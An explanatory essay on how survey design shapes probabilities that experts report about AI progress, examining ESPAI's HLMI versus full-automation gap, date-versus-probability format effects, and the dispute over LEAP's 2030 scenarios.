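# How survey design shapes the probabilities experts report

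## What an expert probability survey measures and how a design effect is detected

An expert probability survey is a questionnaire in which specialists state how likely they think a future event is, or when they expect it. Governments, companies and researchers use such surveys for events that have no track record, such as a nuclear war, the automation of all human work or human extinction. Each answer depends partly on what the respondent knows about the subject and partly on the questionnaire, because respondents react to the definition of the event, the format of the answer and the material on the page. Anyone using the published numbers needs a way to separate the two influences.

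### Subjective probability and the reasons for asking experts

Some probabilities are based on counts. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 2 in 1,000 has records of houses and fires. Nobody has such records for human extinction, or for the first year in which machines can do every job. A probability for an event of this kind is *subjective*, meaning that it expresses how confident a person is given what they know. Someone who assigns 20% to an event should be indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. A bet on extinction could never be collected, but people can still compare their confidence in it with the chance of drawing a red ball. Two people with different information can give different subjective probabilities without either being mistaken.

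Survey researchers call the procedure *expert elicitation*. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as the search for "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often in the form of subjective probability distributions. A distribution requires more than one number per question, so a respondent might say that a technology has a one in four chance of arriving by 2045 and an even chance of arriving by 2060.

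In the view of Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, expert elicitation makes sense only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision, not as a cheap replacement for research. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, he also distinguishes topics that some people have a basis for predicting from topics that nobody does. It is not obvious which kind of topic the future of AI is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, concede that the researchers they survey are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

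In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology, Katja Grace, who leads that survey, gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that policy already rests on guesses about the future, mostly unstated, and the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. The second is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey can check this. The second use requires less precision. If many researchers give a probability well above zero, the claim is refuted even if their answers are off by a few percentage points. The same error matters more to a government weighing the cost of a regulation against a 2% or a 6% chance of disaster.

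### Three surveys: ESPAI, LEAP and the XPT

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a project of AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. As AI Impacts describes it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, respondents estimate when AI will match human abilities and how quickly the field will advance, and judge whether the results will be good or bad for humanity.

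The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking the same people new questions about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The questions cover what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how this will affect things such as electricity consumption and working hours.

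The Forecasting Research Institute also held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, domain experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of global catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. Participants also tried to persuade one another, and the organisers offered incentives for both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

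### Two views of what a respondent reports

A respondent who writes "15%" may be reporting a belief of about that strength that she already held, or she may have formed the number only when asked, from whatever the question brought to mind. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a book chapter on measuring values, contrasts these two views. On the first, elicitation procedures are "neutral tools" that translate an existing opinion into usable form. On the second, the construction view, the procedures can become major forces in shaping the opinion that people express. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take the construction view of preferences, arguing that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they build specific preferences out of more basic values.

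Both works are about what people want rather than what they expect, so applying them to probabilities is an analogy, though it seems a reasonable one. An AI researcher may have firm views on the cost of computing and the clumsiness of current robots without ever having estimated the probability that machines will do all human work by 2050. The ESPAI team allows for such respondents. When it asks how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the lowest answer option includes the example "I can't remember thinking about this."

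The two views lead to different predictions about a change of wording. If respondents read off a belief, two clear descriptions of the same event should produce the same typical answer, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Any remaining gap should come from misreading, and clearer wording should close it. If respondents construct the answer, the gap should persist in large samples, and its direction should depend on what each wording brings to mind. For example, a question about a dam failure should produce higher probabilities if it opens with a description of a historic flood than if it opens with the inspection schedule, even if every respondent knows about both. The gap should also be wider on unfamiliar subjects, and better wording could not eliminate it, because any wording brings something to mind.

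*Knowing What You Want* lists three ways elicitation can distort responses when people's opinions are unformed. It can confuse people, which adds random error. It can hint at the "correct" response, which adds systematic error. It can also suggest that an opinion is clearer than it is, which makes judgments too extreme. Only the random error averages out in a large survey.

Probably neither view is right for every respondent. In a discussion below the XPT announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the tournament's experts had already considered their views, so the method of asking would affect them less. Another reader replied that a smaller effect can still be large, and that experts in AI can still be influenced by numbers on the page. Both accept that the effect varies with how settled the belief is, but they disagree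 about its size among experts, which an experiment can measure.

Paying respondents for accuracy does not remove this difficulty. Murphy and colleagues tie rewards in LEAP to *proper scoring rules*, payment formulas that give respondents the highest average reward for stating what they believe. In one such rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A respondent whose real belief is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The rule rewards honesty and gives people a reason to think harder. But the proof assumes that the respondent has a belief *q* to report, and on the construction view the question may have helped to produce that belief.

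### Design effect, framing, calibration and coherence

A *design effect* is a change in reported probabilities that the questionnaire causes, as opposed to a difference in what respondents know. Suppose engineers give a dam a 4% chance of failing within 50 years when the answer scale runs from 0 to 10%, and comparable engineers give the same dam 12% when the scale runs from 0 to 100%. The eight points are a design effect. (Sampling statisticians use the same words for a ratio of variances, which is unrelated.)

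*Framing* is the choice of how to present a given question. A survey can ask for the chance that the dam fails within 50 years or the chance that it lasts 50 years. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that psychologists seem to reserve "framing effect" for cases like this, where the same information is put in positive or negative form. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute use the term more widely, for instance for the choice between asking for a date and asking for a probability. A design effect can also arise without reframing, as when the survey team adds a chart or an answer category.

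*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 200 days and it rains on about 140 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for extinction or the automation of all work. Murphy and colleagues therefore include questions that resolve within months or a few years, partly to find out whether people who are accurate over short periods hold distinctive views about the long run. These questions are useful, but they provide only an indirect test of long-range forecasts.

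*Coherence* means that a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. AI Impacts gives the example that if an event has a 5% chance of happening within 100 years, it must have at least a 5% chance of ever happening. Someone who answers 5% for the next 100 years and 3% for all time is incoherent, and we can tell without waiting for the outcome. Coherent answers can still be badly wrong, as when a forecaster in a desert gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every morning.

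Combining answers can produce an incoherent result even when each respondent's answers are coherent. Suppose three respondents divide 100% among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and answer 80, 10, 10; 10, 80, 10; and 10, 10, 80. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30%. The averages are 33⅓% each and add up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues report averages for questions of this type and medians for most others. A reader should check how the survey team pooled the answers before blaming the wording for an incoherent result.

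### The split-ballot experiment

Researchers detect a design effect with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. The following example uses invented numbers.

A survey team randomly assigns 400 shipping experts to two versions of a question, 200 to each. Version A asks for the probability that ships without a crew will carry more than half of the world's sea freight in 2050. Version B asks for the probability that ships with a crew will still carry half or more of it. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so subtracting a version B answer from 100% gives the equivalent version A answer. The median answer to version A is 30%. The median answer to version B is 55%, which converts to 45%, so the two groups differ by 15 percentage points.

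Random assignment makes it unlikely that the fifteen-point gap between the halves arose only because the experts in the second half know more. Suppose that 80 of the 400 experts have seen unpublished trials of crewless ships and would all answer above 50% for crewless freight, while the answers of the other 320 are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. Random assignment puts about 40 of the well-informed experts in each half, and a split at least as uneven as 48 to 32 occurs in only about six draws out of a hundred. With a 48 to 32 split, the median would be about 33% in the half with 48 and about 30% in the half with 32, which accounts for three of the fifteen points.

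The same reasoning applies to optimism, age, nationality and every other trait respondents had before the random draw, including traits that nobody recorded. To account for all of them at once, the team can convert the answers to a common form, shuffle all 400 into two new random halves, record the gap between the medians, and repeat this 10,000 times. If very few shuffles produce a gap of at least 15 points, chance is a poor explanation for the original gap, and the remaining explanation is the version of the question.

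The conclusion depends on a few conditions. The two halves must stay comparable to the end. If version B is so tedious that the busiest experts give up, those who finish are no longer a random half. The versions should also differ in only one respect. ESPAI's two questions about complete automation, one about tasks and the other about occupations, differ in their definitions, instructions and preceding questions, so Grace and colleagues cannot say which of these causes the gap between the answers. If one version includes new facts, such as a chart of past freight volumes, the experiment still shows that the questionnaire caused the difference, but part of the shift may come from experts learning those facts.

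If the same person answers both versions of a question, the answers may agree only because of arithmetic. Someone who has just written 30% for crewless ships can subtract to get the matching answer, 70%. In ESPAI, half the respondents estimate the probability of reaching each milestone by given years, and the other half estimate the years by which that probability reaches given levels. Grace and colleagues kept each respondent to one format throughout to limit confusion.

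### Why the experiment does not identify the better version

In the shipping example, the two halves had the same knowledge on average but gave median probabilities of 30% and 45% for the same event. The answers are inconsistent between the halves, though no single expert contradicted himself. If both versions had accurately measured what such experts believe, the medians would have agreed, so at least one version is misleading.

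The two medians alone do not show which version distorted the experts' answers. The experts' typical belief may be 30%, with version B raising their answers, or 45%, with version A lowering them. It may also be 20%, in which case both versions raised them. On the construction view, many of the experts may have had no belief definite enough for either version to distort. Even if a median accurately reflects what the experts believe, it could be a poor forecast, and checking that requires comparing it with outcomes.

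Grace and colleagues write that they do not know whether one of ESPAI's two formats is more accurate, and they combine the two with equal weight. In the shipping example, equal weighting of the medians gives 37.5%. If the true belief lies between 30% and 45%, this average is at most 7.5 points off. If the true belief is 20%, the average is off by 17.5 points, while version A alone would have been off by 10. Averaging is a sensible hedge for someone who has no reason to prefer either version, but it cannot correct an error that both versions share.

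AI Impacts puts several variants of its extinction question to random subsets of respondents and treats similar answers as a sign of robustness. Similar answers do suggest that the differences between the variants matter little, but they cannot rule out an effect of something all the variants share, such as asking for a percentage.

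## Defining the event that respondents are asked to forecast

A survey team has to define the event before it can choose an answer format. "Human-level AI" could mean a program that matches people in written examinations, one that can do any office job, or machines that can replace every worker, including manual workers. Even experts who agree completely about the technology will give a different date for each event. This is not a design effect, because the questions are different. It is harder to interpret the results when two definitions seem to describe the same event but still get different answers. ESPAI has included such a pair since 2016.

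### ESPAI's two definitions of complete automation

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, they tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody buys it.

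The survey team asks one random group of respondents about HLMI and another about FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%. The last column is the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
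| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The years for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported the years for the 2024 round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For HLMI in the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059, which is the figure AI Impacts first announced. Grace and colleagues explain in their preprint that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

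All these years also depend on how the team pools the answers. It fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Medians can give quite different dates. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. This puts the even chance in 2116, twenty years before the pooled figure but still 55 years after the pooled date for HLMI.

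The gap between HLMI and FAOL shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024 because both waits roughly halved. FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI (last column), so the smaller gap doesn't seem to mean that researchers are starting to treat the two events as one.

### Why FAOL should not come later

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, HLMI implies FAOL. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and explains the risks to relatives. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these, and so can do the surgeon's job. The same is true of every other job, so the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. In the pooled forecasts of 2023 it is lower. The probability of HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50%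 in 2116.

If anything, FAOL should arrive before HLMI, because "every task" also covers things that nobody does for a living. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi calls HLMI a very high bar for similar reasons, since it covers all tasks, including physical ones, and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. The wording of FAOL is also slightly more lenient. It requires only that "machines could be built to carry out the task", whereas HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" every task. In the FAOL phrase, "the task" refers to an occupation, so the survey team was treating occupations as tasks when it wrote the question.

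The weak point in this argument is that someone has to notice which task needs doing next, switch between tasks and take responsibility for the result. An accounting firm with cheap programs for forty tasks might still need an accountant to run them. Running them is strictly one more task, so HLMI covers it, but a respondent who reads "every task" may picture only the forty and overlook the accountant's role. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising but accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

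### Possible causes of the gap

The team assigned the questions at random, so the gap almost certainly comes from the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues could not identify which part was responsible, and according to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear to them after the 2024 round. Their preprint lists several possible causes, and some of the survey's other results are relevant to them.

If people picture short, well-defined items when they read "every task", they will tend to overlook the hardest ones. One comparison in the 2023 data fits this. Each respondent also gave forecasts for four out of 39 narrower tasks, one of which was solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the pooled forecasts, the probability reached 50% after 27 years for this task and after 24 years for HLMI, which would mean that machines could do every task three years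 before they could do this one. The two forecasts are not strictly contradictory, because machines could be better than human mathematicians without having solved those problems, and the task question has its own definition of feasibility (one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year). Still, the comparison gives some reason to suspect that the HLMI date is too early, and not only that the FAOL date is too late.

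Another result, however, supports the shorter forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from that pace gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers a single area, and complete automation requires even the slowest area to reach human-level performance.

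Respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the instruction. Grace and colleagues consider this possible from their experience of testing the questions. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, and reaching that would take longer than building the machines. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, misreads the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This shows that the mistake is easy to make, but not how many respondents made it. A survey could test this by adding a third version that explicitly asks about adoption. If that version produced about the same date as the present FAOL question, many respondents have probably been answering about adoption.

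The preprint also suggests that people might think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The FAOL respondents' own examples count against this. Each respondent named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The largest categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Construction and repair work was not in the top five, although one would expect more answers of that kind if the difficulty of automating physical work had pushed the FAOL forecasts into the next century.

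HLMI respondents were also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", whereas FAOL respondents were free to allow for wars and economic collapse. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two forecasts, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it. It could account for the 69 years between the 50% dates. If the HLMI forecast reached 80% by 2116, for example, a 37.5% chance of a lasting disruption would lower it to 50%. The earlier part of the curve is much harder to explain this way. A straight line between the 2027 and 2047 figures puts HLMI at about 30% in 2037, when FAOL stands at 10%. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to see a two in three chance that something stops AI progress within 14 years of the survey.

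Finally, the FAOL question comes at the end of a series. Respondents first give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then for the one they named as among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written 2120 for that occupation would contradict themselves by giving an earlier date for all occupations. HLMI respondents get no such reminder that "every" includes the last item. The reminder could have a large effect. If each of ten occupations had a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060, and these chances were independent, the chance of all ten being automatable by then would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Occupations are not independent, since one breakthrough could automate many at once, so the correct figure lies between 35% and 90%. People who never think about the last item may answer 90%, in which case the series improves the FAOL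 answers. But it could also distort them, if one vivid example of an occupation that is hard to automate leads respondents to give too late a date.

I think the most plausible of these causes are the series of occupations and respondents misreading the question as being about adoption, but the existing data cannot confirm this because ESPAI varies all the possible causes at once.

A team could measure the effect of the word ("task" or "occupation"), the condition about disruption, and the preceding series of examples by varying each independently, which would take eight versions of the question. The 2,488 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 would have given 311 respondents per version, and the team could have compared 1,244 people with 1,244 others for each of the three changes.

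### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

Much the same ambiguity came up in a dispute over LEAP in November 2025. Most LEAP questions have answers that anyone can look up later, such as the share of US rideshare trips taken in autonomous vehicles. The first wave also included a broader question, for which respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They were to consider what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counted only if a system could show it reliably, at a cost no higher than a 2025 professional's salary for the same working time.

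In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It resolves most customer complaints, writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and books a week-long family holiday, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people do. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

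Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which progress more or less stagnates. She later added that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whom she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a comparable household robot until mid-2032.

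Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied below the post that respondents were asked which scenario matches *best*. Someone who expects stagnation can therefore choose "slow". He thought that most of the capabilities in the slow scenario were close to what existed in 2025. He read the scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in the jobs it mentions without replacing the workers, whereas Bouchard had read the same lines as the automation of several kinds of labour. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report but was commenting unofficially, added that some people had told the team that the slow scenario had already happened.

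The words "best matching" solve the logical problem, since every possible future now belongs to one of the three scenarios. But a respondent who expects no progress gives the same answer as one who expects everything in the slow scenario, so their answers don't distinguish the two views. The label "slow" may also suggest that this much progress is the least a sensible person would expect. How a survey divides the possible outcomes can itself shift the probabilities respondents report, an effect called partition dependence. Toby Crisford, another commenter, pointed out that the question mixes disagreement about what AI can do today with disagreement about how fast it will improve.

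Tereick argued that the responses gave little sign that the scenarios had shifted the answers, since they did not suggest that most people saw the slow scenario as a very high bar. Bouchard correctly replied that nobody can tell from a single version, and compared this to running a drug trial without a control group. Her main example was less apt. She attributed the 69-year gap in ESPAI to essentially one changed word, but the two questions also differ in their instructions and in what precedes them. Murphy agreed that framing always matters and said that LEAP includes tests of it, with results to follow. He defended the short list of scenarios as a compromise, because a longer list takes more effort to read and tired respondents give worse answers.

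### Predicting other respondents' answers

Bouchard's other objection was that the institute had reported forecasts of panelists' opinions as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. LEAP had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute reported the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a model that predicts 55% of the vote for Joe Biden may give him a 70% or a 90% chance of winning, but certainly not a 55% chance.

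Some algebra shows how far a predicted vote can be from a probability. Let *q* be a respondent's probability that rapid progress will really be the best match. Let *a* be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it is not. The share she should expect on average is

*s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct, *a* is 100%, *b* is 0 and *s* equals *q*. Otherwise, *s* and *q* are equal only by coincidence. If a respondent answers 23% and expects *a* to be 80% and *b* to be 15%, her probability of rapid progress is about 12%. If she gives the same answer but expects 70% and 5%, it is about 28%. Nobody can tell from the 23% alone which of these she believes.

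The best answer also depends on the scoring. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. Volcanologists will agree on whether it has, so the result will be close to either 0 or 100%. She reasoned that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is correct if the penalty is the distance between the answer and the result. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the best answer is 51%. Few respondents will work this out while filling in a questionnaire, and some probably just wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was.

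Murphy defended the format by saying that it makes it possible to reward accuracy. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes. He called this intersubjective resolution and pointed to earlier research that relies on the wisdom of crowds. The problem is real, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) also address it: some questions do not resolve for many years, and organisers still want to know who is good at forecasting. But a team can compare respondents with their peers without asking about those peers. The measures in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* compare a person's forecasts with those of other forecasters, so respondents can still forecast the event itself.

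Asking people to predict a result that depends on others sometimes works better than asking what they themselves will do. Rothschild (2011) found that polls asking voters who they expect to win pick the winner more often than polls asking how they will vote. Voters know something about how their friends and relatives will vote, and the election soon gives a clear result. An AI researcher has much less information when she predicts how several hundred colleagues will describe the world in five years.

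By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey. The announcement now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it cannot show what respondents had in mind when they answered.

A study of economists by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities has since used similar scenarios. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists gave moderate progress by 2030 a 47% probability and rapid progress 14%. These figures may not be comparable with LEAP's percentages, because the economists may have predicted votes rather than given probabilities. The questionnaire should show which they were asked to do.

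### Choices for the designer

A designer can prevent some of these misunderstandings with precise *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The criteria should specify the evidence, the deadline and who decides, as well as what the machine must cost and how reliable it must be. LEAP's rideshare question does this well. Autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of US rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024, and the median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030. Such precision narrows the question, however. Murphy acknowledges that LEAP's easily resolvable questions give a less complete picture of AI capabilities, which is why the team also wanted scenarios. A team that wants both a belief and something it can score can first ask for the probability of each scenario, then ask about the panel's vote in a separate question.

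For an event as broad as the automation of all work, no single definition is obviously right, so it makes sense to assign several at random and publish all the results. Someone who sees only ESPAI's 2047 will get a very different impression from someone who sees only its 2116. The definitions should then stay the same from round to round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gives a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. That is close to ESPAI's estimates from the rounds before and after, 2061 and 2060, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team had reworded the definition of HLMI, so the agreement may be accidental.

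Looser definitions can produce very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said that artificial general intelligence already exists. The poll defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and did not mention physical work or cost. The sample is small and the poll came almost two years after the latest ESPAI round, so the wording is only one possible reason for the difference.

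When a question lists scenarios, respondents need a way to reject all of them. Tereick conceded that LEAP could have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios. A single "none of these" option would be less informative, because it would combine people who expect stagnation with people who expect something beyond the rapid scenario. Two extra options, "less than slow" and "more than rapid", would separate these groups and add only two lines to the questionnaire.

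## Asking for a date or for a probability

Once a survey team has defined the event, it can name a year and ask how likely the event is by then (a fixed-years question), or name a probability and ask how long the event will take to become that likely (a fixed-probabilities question). In ESPAI's 2023 round, the researchers who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far in the future as those who gave dates, although the choice between the two formats is in principle a matter of convenience.

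### Two ways to sample one curve

A person's beliefs about when an event will happen form a *cumulative curve*, *F*(*t*), which gives the probability that the event happens within *t* years. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In a fixed-years question, the survey team chooses *t* and the respondent gives *F*(*t*). In a fixed-probabilities question, the team chooses a probability *p* and the respondent gives the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = *p*.

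Suppose an engineer thinks that commercial fusion power has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, an even chance of arriving in the following 20 years if it has not come by then, and so on. Her probability that it arrives within *t* years is *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/20), and her answers should fit this curve whether a survey asks for probabilities or dates. If it asks for the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years, she should answer 29%, 50% and 75%. If it asks when the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, she should answer 3, 20 and 66 years from now.

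The same logic applies to groups, and it doesn't require drawing a curve. A person gives the event at least a 50% chance within 40 years exactly when her date for a 50% chance is at most 40 years away. Suppose a sample is split at random, and one half is asked for the probability while the other is asked for the date. If the two halves hold the same beliefs, the share who give a probability of at least 50% should match the share who give a date within 40 years. So if the median probability for 40 years is 50%, the median wait for a 50% chance should be 40 years. A gap larger than chance would produce is a design effect.

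People who doubt that an event will ever happen may be unable to give a date for it. Someone who gives fusion power a 30% chance of ever succeeding can estimate the probability that it succeeds by any given year, but she can't name a year by which that probability reaches 50% or 90%. Her only coherent answer is "never", which not every questionnaire accepts.

### The ESPAI experiments

Since its first round, ESPAI has randomly assigned respondents to give either dates or probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, calls the two formats logically equivalent but reports that the format affected answers to every timing question, as it had in pilot studies. In a regression that also accounts for region, gender, citations and seniority, the typical wait for HLMI was about 29% shorter among people who gave dates than among those who gave probabilities.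 The sample was small, and the standard error is compatible with a difference of anywhere from 1% to 49%.

The 2022 and 2023 rounds showed an effect in the same direction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one half how many years it would take for each milestone to have "a small chance (10%)", an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible, and the other half for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, or 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. The 40 had slipped into an earlier round by mistake, and the team kept it for the sake of consistency. (The 2016 report itself lists 10, 25 and 50 years.)

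In the pooled forecasts for 2023, the probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2040 among people who gave dates and in 2057 among people who gave probabilities. The published year, 2047, combines both groups' forecasts. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the published date moved between 2022 and 2023.

Adamczewski lists the median answers before any processing:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
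|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, the two halves differ by a factor of two at both points that can be compared directly in the table. The 10% chance comes after 5 years in one format and 10 in the other, and the 50% chance after 20 years in one and 40 in the other. The difference was therefore already in the answers before the later statistical analysis. For FAOL, the 10% chance comes after 40 years in one format and 50 in the other, a smaller relative difference.

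The forecasts for retail salespeople differ more. About 85% of respondents who gave dates expected this occupation to have at least an even chance of being automatable by 2043. Only about half of those who gave probabilities put the chance for 2043 at 50% or more, though the two shares should have been equal.

None of this undermines the shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, because both rounds used both formats and a constant format effect would have affected both results in the same way. When Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using only the people who gave dates, the change in the 50% date for HLMI was still statistically significant (p = .0001).

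Differences between surveys can reflect the questions asked as well as changes in expert opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2061 in ESPAI's first round a few years later. The earlier survey asked only for years, the format that produces earlier dates. It also used an easier definition, under which a machine need only do most human professions as well as a typical person. The later date in ESPAI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become more cautious.

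### Why the formats might disagree

The 2016 report cites two earlier works on the psychology of forecasting, a 2013 conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and a 2016 article by Wallsten and colleagues, as having documented differences between the formats. It offers no psychological explanation of its own, but a few possible explanations can be tested with the raw answers.

Some respondents may misread the fixed-years question as asking about separate periods. For example, someone might think HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next 10 years, 25% in the 10 years after that and 30% in the following 20. His cumulative probabilities are 20%, 45% and 75%, so he reaches 50% after about 23 years. If he writes down 20%, 25% and 30% instead, an analyst will conclude that he sees only a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years. Mistakes of this kind probably do occur. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778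 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers as errors. That check would miss a misreading that produces rising numbers, like the one in this example.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two readings are the same for the first 10 years. A straight line between the HLMI dates for 10% and 50% gives a probability of about 23% after 10 years, but the median answer from people who gave probabilities was 10%.

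The verbal labels could also matter. A researcher who responds to "small chance" and ignores the 10% might give the first year in which HLMI seems possible, and one who responds to "high chance" might give the year in which its probability reaches 75%. Both readings would make the dates earlier. However, "even chance" leaves much less room for interpretation, and the medians for that label are still 20 years apart.

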